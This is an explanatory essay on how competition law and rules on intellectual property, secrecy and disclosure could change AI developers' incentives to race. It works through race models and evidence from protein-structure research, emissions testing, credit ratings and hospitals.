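# Using competition law and rules on intellectual property and secrecy to shape the AI race

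## The AI race and the two kinds of rule that could change it

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each gains by getting ahead of the others. Writers on AI policy call this the AI race. They worry that speed reduces safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time a developer spends on making its models less likely to cause harm instead of more capable. Governments already have two kinds of rule that affect how much a company gains by being first and how many companies compete. Competition law sets how far companies may combine and cooperate. Rules on intellectual property and secrecy set what a company may own, copy or keep secret.

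### Why a race can lower safety investment

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as work that includes testing a system, studying its likely effects and being willing to delay or drop it. This work slows a company down, and the company may never earn back the cost. The delay hurts most where the first company to reach the market gains an advantage. That company can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do.

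In an example with invented figures, two companies, A and B, each have a new model ready to sell. Three more months of testing would remove a dangerous flaw from either model. Being first to market is worth $10 billion, and if both release at the same time, they get $5 billion each. Each release without that testing carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each company $40 billion and everyone else $400 billion.

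If B waits and A waits too, A earns $5 billion. If B waits and A releases immediately, A takes the full $10 billion, less its expected loss from a disaster (2% of $40 billion, or $0.8 billion), which leaves $9.2 billion. If B releases immediately and A waits, A earns nothing and still faces an expected loss of $0.8 billion from B's model. If both release immediately, A gets $5 billion less an expected loss of $1.6 billion, or $3.4 billion. So A does better by releasing without testing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip the tests and expect $3.4 billion each, instead of the $5 billion each would earn if both waited. Everyone else faces an expected loss of about $16 billion.

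Two separate quantities, the prize and the shared hazard, produce this result. The prize is the extra amount a developer earns by leading. The shared hazard is the risk of a disaster that would hurt all developers and the public, whichever developer caused it. A would win the prize by being fastest, but it counts only its own $40 billion of the $480 billion that a disaster would cost in total. Both companies would wait if the prize fell below $1.6 billion or if a disaster cost each of them more than $250 billion. Formal race models include more factors, such as how far apart the rivals are.

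Real companies differ from A and B in important ways. Customers avoid products they think are unsafe, and courts and regulators can penalize a careless company. Askell and her co-authors think these pressures are weaker for AI than in most industries, partly because buyers can hardly judge how risky a complex model is, and partly because a failure would also harm people who never bought the product. They also concede that being first is not always an advantage. A later company can learn from the leader's research and the market's reaction, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. Finally, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not believe it is true.

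Still, at least one developer seems to reason much as A does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will not do most of what it calls "pacing the frontier" unless the whole industry does it too. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. This is a commentator's paraphrase, not the company's wording, but it fits the example of a developer that would accept a delay if its rivals did and won't go first. Whether rivals may lawfully agree on such a delay was disputed in 2026.

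### Who is racing, and who pays for it

A frontier developer is a company or public body building AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The research group Epoch AI tracks five American ones. The table gives its estimates of the computing power each had at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

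| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nearly all rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Nearly all rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
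| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which was ahead. The list also leaves out the leading Chinese developers. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that they could count as frontier developers too, and explains that it began with the American companies because it knows them better. How far the Chinese developers trail affects how much any American rule can achieve.

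OpenAI and Anthropic have to rent their chips from a small number of companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of these companies build their own AI, and several have invested in the AI developers that rent chips from them.

OpenAI has raised money from several large companies. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. By October SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in total and held about 13% of OpenAI, according to a Chinese news report, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Amazon holds roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in Insider Monkey's *Amazon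 (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Microsoft is an older and larger backer. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts its stake at 27% and that of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation at 26%, though the year's new investment may have diluted both. The foundation still appoints the board. Microsoft also earns revenue directly from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

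Anthropic's backers overlap with OpenAI's. Amazon has invested in Anthropic since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Just before the share sale in November, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Those shares generally carry no votes. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general voting power, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic had in turn committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026). Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

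Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and within months it was renting out huge amounts of computing power to Anthropic and Google. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) compares this to running a property business. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money this way and had pushed some of its own AI projects aside, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. But SpaceX is still in the AI race. In August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, as Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

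The five developers look independent of one another in the decision that A and B faced, whether to release now or test for longer. Anthropic's founders and trust, OpenAI's foundation and three separate parent companies each control one developer, and none of the five controls another. The developers' profits are less separate. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so it loses only about 86 cents net for each dollar of profit that moves from Google to Anthropic. Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI and does well if either wins. SpaceX would lose its largest source of income if its tenants stopped growing.

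The White House was relaxed about all this, at least in the spring. At an antitrust event in Washington on 26 March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" and that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs." He also called it a blessing that every week one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark, and he warned antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

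Baasch's count matches Epoch AI's, and the disagreement is about where the market is heading. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the industry to become less competitive because the established technology companies control the chips, the data and the routes to customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give an economic reason to expect the same. Training a leading model costs a great deal and running it for one more customer costs very little, so the biggest producer has the lowest average cost and the market tends towards one or a few sellers. None of this contradicts Baasch, who was speaking about "right now". But A and B skipped their tests under the same weekly leapfrogging that Baasch welcomed. Competition that benefits customers may therefore make AI less safe, and Baasch doesn't address this in the reported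 remarks.

### The first lever: competition law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, has three main parts.

Merger control is the legal power to review, block or set conditions on deals that combine companies. The main US test comes from the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. A second set of rules covers agreements between rivals that stay separate. Price fixing is the classic offence, but a deal between A and B to hold back their products for three months could also draw scrutiny, whatever the motive. The remaining rules restrain dominant firms, which may break the law if they use their position to shut out competitors, though dominance itself is legal. CSET's worry that the owners of computing power could pick the winners in AI concerns this kind of conduct.

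A government can apply competition law strictly to prevent consolidation, or relax it to permit consolidation. Consolidation means joining AI research under fewer independent decision-makers, whether by merger, investment, licence, mass hiring or a joint project. A government can also let competitors cooperate without consolidating through an antitrust exemption, which is a law or official waiver that allows agreements competition law might otherwise forbid.

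The example illustrates the case for relaxing competition law. If A and B merged, the new company would collect $10 billion whether it tested or not, and with no rival to beat, it would have good reason to test. Vipra and Korinek make the same point about concentrated markets in general. They also list drawbacks, including higher prices, the capture of regulators by the companies they oversee, and the danger of an entire economy depending on one model with one set of faults. The merged company would also still ignore the $400 billion that a disaster would cost everyone else.

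### The second lever: ownership, copying and secrecy

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use and sell an invention, usually for twenty years from the application, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright protects a particular piece of expression, such as a book or a computer program, against copying, but does not protect the idea behind it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. That protection lasts as long as the secrecy does, but it does not stop a rival from using the same information after working it out independently.

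Duties to disclose have the opposite effect. They force a company to reveal information it would rather keep private, either to the public or only to a regulator. Securities law already does this, and it is why outsiders know how large a stake Amazon holds in Anthropic. But it leaves gaps. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen business ties, only four of which both sides had named.

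These rules affect the race by changing how much it is worth to lead. A developer that can keep its best methods to itself stays ahead for longer, so leading is worth more and developers have more reason to hurry. Weaker protection makes leading less valuable, but it also lets followers catch up, which shrinks the lead. Askell and her co-authors note that a front-runner with a large lead has less incentive to trade safety for speed. It is hard to say in the abstract which effect is stronger.

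Competition law is meant to protect customers from high prices and poor choice, patents and copyright to reward inventors and authors, trade secret law to stop theft, and securities law to inform investors. Legislators wrote none of these laws to make AI safe, and using them to protect safety investment is still a proposal, not settled practice. An official who wanted to approve a merger because it would slow a race would have to justify the approval under a legal test about competition.

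### The choices, in order

Anyone who takes the proposal seriously has to make several decisions. Their order matters because a sensible merger policy depends on first deciding how many developers there should be.

1. What is pushing developers to cut safety: the size of the prize, the closeness of their rivals, or the small part of the hazard that each one bears?
2. Does the evidence from other industries, and from AI so far, show that competition lowers safety at all?
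3. How many independent frontier developers should there be?
4. Which deals should the authorities block, allow or attach conditions to, and should they treat a large stake without votes as a kind of merger?
5. Which safety agreements may rivals make, and how can officials stop those agreements from becoming a cartel?
6. What should a developer be able to own, and what should its rivals be free to copy?
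7. What must a developer disclose, and who should see it?
8. Which of these answers still hold if developers in other countries don't follow the same rules?

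## Working out what pushes developers to cut safety

Companies A and B were exactly level, so their example can't show how much a close rival matters. It also combines the effects of the prize and the shared hazard. A policymaker has to separate these pressures because different laws act on them. Weaker protection for patents and trade secrets shrinks the prize. Merger policy changes how many rivals there are and how close they are. If the main problem is that each developer bears only a small part of the hazard, a speed limit for everyone or a joint project addresses the cause more directly.

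Researchers can't rerun the AI race under different conditions, so most of the reasoning comes from mathematical models. Two of them are simple enough to work through by hand. A 2013 model treats the race as a single decision about safety, and a November 2026 model calculates how much risk reduction a developer would demand in return for a month's delay.

### A race decided once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n developers competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published the paper in 2016, and later models of the race still build on it or argue with it. It has four ingredients:

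- Each developer has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each developer chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The developer with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity".

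Enmity (e) depends more on incentives than on feelings. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies A and B, winning was worth $10 billion, losing $0 and a disaster -$40 billion. Losing was a fifth of the way from winning to disaster, so their enmity was about 0.2.

The other parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 1, the gap between the best and worst possible developers equals what a developer gains by dropping every precaution. When µ is 10, cutting corners hardly helps.

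Suppose all developers can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second-placed developer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second developer can win only by setting its own safety below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth at most s − Δ. Standing aside is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. So the second developer stands aside as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if its lead exceeds e, which matches the paper's result.

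For example, if two developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, its score would drop to 0.4, and the second developer could overtake it with safety just below 0.2. The second developer would do so, because it gets nothing from losing and would have an almost 20% chance of success. When the leader chooses 0.3, the second developer would have to abandon safety completely to win, and would gain nothing by doing so.

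The gap between the best and second-best of n developers averages µ/(n + 1). If µ is at most e, the average disaster risk is therefore 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When e and µ are both 1, this risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two developers and 83% for five.

Now suppose no developer knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this described AI in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All developers then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain is εes/µ. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the developer would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), again capped at 1, as in the paper. With e and µ at 1, the disaster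 risk is 1 − 1/n, or 50% for two developers and 80% for five.

In the paper's remaining case, each developer knows only its own capability x. Its chance of beating all its rivals is (x/µ) to the power n − 1, and the same balancing gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. With two developers at full enmity, each sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%, the same as with public capabilities. In general, the risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1.

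The table applies the three formulas with µ = 1.

| What developers know | Two developers, e = 1 | Five developers, e = 1 | Two developers, e = 0.5 | Five developers, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The paper is best known for its finding that information is dangerous, and the top row is the safest in every column. But with five developers at full enmity, the difference is only three percentage points. And once enmity falls to 0.5, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see it is far ahead has no reason to take risks.

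The frightening figures depend heavily on the assumption of full enmity. At A and B's enmity of 0.2, the public-capability formula gives a 19% risk for two developers and 39% for five, and the no-information formula gives zero for both. The private-information formula also gives strange results when enmity is low. With two developers and µ = 1, it leaves a 33% risk even as enmity approaches zero, when nobody should care who wins. The scores are then so close that a minute cut in safety still greatly improves a developer's odds of winning. It's hard to believe real companies would act on this, so the private case deserves the least weight of the three.

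### What this implies for the levers

Each extra developer adds risk when developers know everyone's capabilities or no one's, including their own. When each knows only its own, extra developers can reduce risk if skill matters a lot, because only weak developers then take risks, and a weak one seldom beats four rivals. This exception has little practical importance. At an enmity of 0.5, five developers are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already about 5% or less. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to address the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

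This conclusion is about averages, though, and a merger authority judges particular deals. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, with full enmity and everything public. The leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses safety of 0.4. If the two followers merge and their combined capability is 0.85, the lead and the leader's safety both fall to 0.05. The merger leaves one fewer developer but raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 95%. The published model leaves this out because its mergers remove a competitor without making the remaining ones any stronger.

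Anything that gives the loser a share of the winner's success lowers **enmity** (e). The paper suggests building trust, sharing technology, running joint projects and agreeing on common aims. In the model, halving enmity reduces risk exactly as much as doubling µ, both when capabilities are public and when nobody knows them. Governments can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, so enmity is the more useful target.

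Developers could reduce enmity by promising in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the Armstrong model. The winner donates a fraction of its prize to good causes, which losers dislike less than seeing a rival keep the money. If enmity starts at 1, the pledge is half the prize, and developers regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. With two developers and µ = 1, that lowers the public-capability risk from 67% to about 49%.

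Developers often gain from this too, because a smaller but safer prize can be worth more than a large one they are likely to destroy. The weak point is enforcement, since a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Shareholdings are a less fragile way to do the same thing, because the loser already owns its share. Google's stake in Anthropic works this way, but it gives Anthropic nothing if Google wins.

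**Ownership and copying.** Stronger patents and trade secrets lengthen the leader's lead (Δ) and make the prize more valuable, which raises enmity (e). The leader's safety is Δ/e. If stronger protection lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.9 instead, safety falls to 0.33. Protection makes the leader safer only when it lengthens the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Nobody has measured either percentage for AI.

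**Information.** Taken literally, the model is an argument against making developers reveal how capable their AI systems are, but later work gives reasons not to read it that way. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to use a dangerous military technology, finds that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. One is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability.

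A deeper problem with the Armstrong race is that developers all choose their level of safety at once, a single time, so they can't respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. There is a point at which a company would rather stop if its rival has stopped too. If stopping is instantly visible, either company can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and follow, so the race always ends by that point. But if secrecy delays the news long enough, this model also has an equilibrium in which both companies race until disaster, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone.

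But faster detection can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first, particularly when it suspects that its rival might never stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models companies that can slow down and speed up again. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. The companies race if the danger beyond the threshold is low, and keep pace with the threshold without any government making them if the danger is high. In between, either outcome can last. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

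These results are largely compatible because they involve different kinds of information. In the 2013 Armstrong model, developers learn how close their rivals are, which can make them take more risks. In the later models, they learn whether a rival has slowed down, which makes it safer for them to slow down too. Real AI developers watch one another for years, so the later models describe them better on this point, and the Armstrong finding is a weak reason to oppose disclosure.

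### How much delay costs a developer

Another limitation of the Armstrong model is that enmity combines the attraction of winning with indifference to the harm a developer does to others, so the model doesn't show which matters more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two and quantifies each.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A disaster at any developer wipes out all three. If there is no disaster, every developer keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π. Arriving earlier improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

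Going slower gives safety research more time, so developers know more by the time they reach each dangerous level of capability. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by nearly two thirds. But developers who go slower also spend more months running models that are already dangerous, which adds to the hazard. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month the "value of a month". At the racing speed, it is 8.3%. If all three developers took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

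A developer will accept the extra month only if its value clears a hurdle, which the formula puts at Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The symbols have these meanings and baseline values:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month. It reflects the ordinary preference for having money sooner.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start matters, here 0.075. A developer one year ahead of a rival has odds 2.5 times as good. If its two rivals are level with each other, it wins 55% of the time instead of a third.
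- π (pi, but not the number 3.14) is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain, here 0.5. In the formula, π = Π/(Π + NB), so a value of 0.5 with three developers means the prize is three times as large as B.

A developer that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It avoids a month of discounting, which is worth 0.25%, and it raises its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%. The prize is worth 3B, so the extra 1.67 percentage points are worth 0.05B. That is 2.5% of the developer's expected stake of 2B (its own business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize). In total, hurrying is worth 2.75% a month.

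The developer weighs this against the added risk to itself. It controls only one of the three places where a disaster could start, so hurrying by a month adds only a third of the hazard that would result if all three did the same. It will hurry unless that third exceeds 2.75%, which requires the hazard from all three hurrying to exceed 8.25%. Of that 8.25%, 0.25% comes from discounting, 0.5% from each developer counting only a third of the hazard, and 7.5% from the contest.

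Under a common rule that sets one speed for all three developers, nobody gains ground by hurrying, and the decision accounts for the whole hazard. Discounting is then the only reason left to hurry, and the hurdle is 0.25%. Racing developers therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the same companies would if they decided together. This comparison doesn't depend on altruism, because the common rule maximizes the developers' own joint profit and the calculation leaves out harm to the public.

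The baseline results are as follows.

| What is in force | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and each counts a third of the hazard | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest, but each counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, and each counts a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

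Racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, while developers under the common rule take 69. With 0.06% of computing power, capability research has practically stopped. A government would struggle to hold an industry to that for years. Gan also tries a rule that may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, but under that rule the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

How much of the gap the contest explains depends on which pressure one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. If each developer already counts the full hazard from its own research, the risk is 33%, and removing the contest lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The shares differ because the pressures multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the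 hazard acts as though every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large.

When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so counting only part of the hazard becomes the larger cause. The total gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The change comes from how Gan sets κ, which represents how much a head start matters. He doesn't observe κ, but assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and picks the value that produces that share. At 75% risk, a month is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the uncounted hazard account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. At 25% risk, a month is worth just 1.7%, so the contest has to account for only about 1 point.

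Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed race below about 12% doesn't need a contest to explain the speed, because discounting and the uncounted hazard are more than enough to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

So the model doesn't establish that the prize is the main cause. It does suggest that a government need not settle the question before acting, because either of two steps would close most of the gap if carried out completely. Making developers count all the hazard from their own research would close 61% of the gap at the higher risk and 80% at the lower one. Removing the contest would close 91% at the higher risk and 69% at the lower one. No law is likely to achieve either step completely, and the table shows little about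 the effect of partial measures.

### Which lever moves which term

| Lever | Effect in the Armstrong model | Effect on Gan's hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing a merger or joint project | Lowers n, but may lengthen or shorten the lead | Lowers N, and with it both terms |
| Sharing profits or holding shares in rivals | Lowers e | Lowers π in effect. Shares in a rival also make the owner count more of the hazard |
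| Holding all developers to one speed | Lets them agree on more safety than any would choose alone | Reduces the hurdle to r |
| Strengthening patents and trade secrets | Lengthens the lead and raises e | Raises κ and π |
| Making it easier to copy rivals | Shortens the lead and lowers e | Lowers κ and π |
| Revealing how capable models are | Moves developers towards the "everyone's capability" case | Changes nothing |
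| Publishing methods immediately | Shrinks the lead towards zero and may lower e | Reduces the hurdle to r, in the ideal case |

Most of the entries are inferences from the formulas, since neither paper models patents or shareholdings directly. The models conflict most sharply over copying and publication. In the Armstrong model, a leader that loses its lead while enmity stays the same also has to give up its safety. In Gan's model, developers always start level, so a closer rival can't make things worse, and easier copying only makes speed less rewarding. Anyone deciding how freely developers may copy one another has to judge whether a safety-conscious leader with a comfortable lead exists or could exist. If not, Gan's answer is the better guide, because there is no lead to protect.

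The table also shows that neither competition law nor intellectual property law makes a developer pay for the damage a disaster would do to others. These laws can only indirectly affect how much of the hazard a developer takes into account, by changing who owns the developers, who makes the decision or who has access to the research.

### The assumptions that matter most

**A single winner.** The Armstrong race ends when one developer builds the AI, and Gan's ends when one developer takes the prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. So far the market looks more like a perpetual race. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's went from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a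 reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, overtaking OpenAI's. OpenAI still tripled its revenue while losing the lead, so losing the lead was far from an enmity of 1.

This matters for safety because steady income gives companies something to protect. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that developers who ignore safety win when a huge final prize is close, unless the risk of a setback is very high. When the prize is distant and most of the reward comes along the way, safer developers do better. But today's revenue doesn't rule out a decisive prize later, and Gan's takeoff period concerns that later stage. If developers expect whoever automates AI research first to gain a permanent lead, they may race for that prize now, however well the runner-up is doing.

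**Fixed safety effort.** The developers in Gan's model always spend 5% on safety and sacrifice time instead. Gan has to fix the figure because serving customers has no value in the model, so a developer free to choose would move the computing power used for that into safety research. The model can therefore show that competition makes companies hurry, but not whether it makes them spend less on safety.

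In Gan's model, requiring developers to spend more on safety reduces the risk of catastrophe, but they offset part of the benefit by moving faster. When every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be 4%. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% increase in its productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but because developers speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

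The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example." Gan adds his own assumptions, including the 50% research share and the size of the prize. When he varies the inputs one at a time, removing the contest as the first step closes 69% to 96% of the gap in the main set of checks. If takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed research share.

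Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on Gan's assumption that safety research keeps making later models less dangerous. If the research taught developers nothing, a slower takeoff would only mean more months living with dangerous models. The value of a month would then be negative at every speed, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

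## Checking whether competition really lowers safety

Race models assume that a company with close rivals will take less care. Economists have tested this assumption in other fields, where they can compare thousands of competitors, and it holds in some markets but not others. The evidence from AI is much thinner, because there are few frontier developers and they all face roughly the same competition.

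### Where competition lowered quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a shape first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures from a public archive that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts that scientists knew before starting, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Races between teams were 60% more common for the promising proteins. Teams finished the promising structures more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from an average structure to one in the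 bottom quarter.

Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at government-funded consortia that try to map as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. The consortia publish papers on 19% of their structures, against 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained everything, the consortia's quality would fall just as steeply on promising proteins, but it fell much less. The difference between the two groups is 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein treat as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition. They also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed they had more competition.

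The consortia differ from other teams in how much they gain by being first. For AI policy, the comparison therefore suggests more about the effect of shrinking the prize for being first than about the effect of removing a rival. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

Vehicle emissions tests give better evidence about the number of rivals. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so the paper estimates that, with each extra rival, about one in every hundred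 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and the effect levelled off at around the sixth.

The details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers. Pass rates did not rise with nearby competition at stations that test only their own organization's fleet, or for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. Garages could fairly easily fool the test computer into passing cars from model years 1996 to 2000, and for those cars each nearby rival added about 0.25 points to the pass rate. For newer cars, which faced a stricter rule, the effect was close to zero. Newer cars also break down less, so there were fewer failures to hide. Still, the same garages tested both groups, which suggests that a tougher test can prevent much of the harm from competition without reducing the number of competitors.

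Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and the companies they judge pay them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to study how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one notch for one company in five.

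The ratings also became less accurate. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch chose where to expand, so this was not a controlled experiment. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time, they found a smaller rise in ratings, of one notch for about one company in nine, and it was only weakly significant. But accounting figures predicted defaults just as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to foresee in general.

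Becker and Milbourn suggest that a credit rating agency protects its reputation because it expects good profits in future, and that a new rival reduces them. A merger authority should therefore distinguish the prize for leading, which can make a company reckless, from the ordinary profits of staying in business, which can make it careful.

### Where competition raised quality

In the 1990s the National Health Service made English hospitals compete, mainly on price, when there was little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Hospitals had improved what their customers could see, such as waiting times, and let less visible parts of care get worse.

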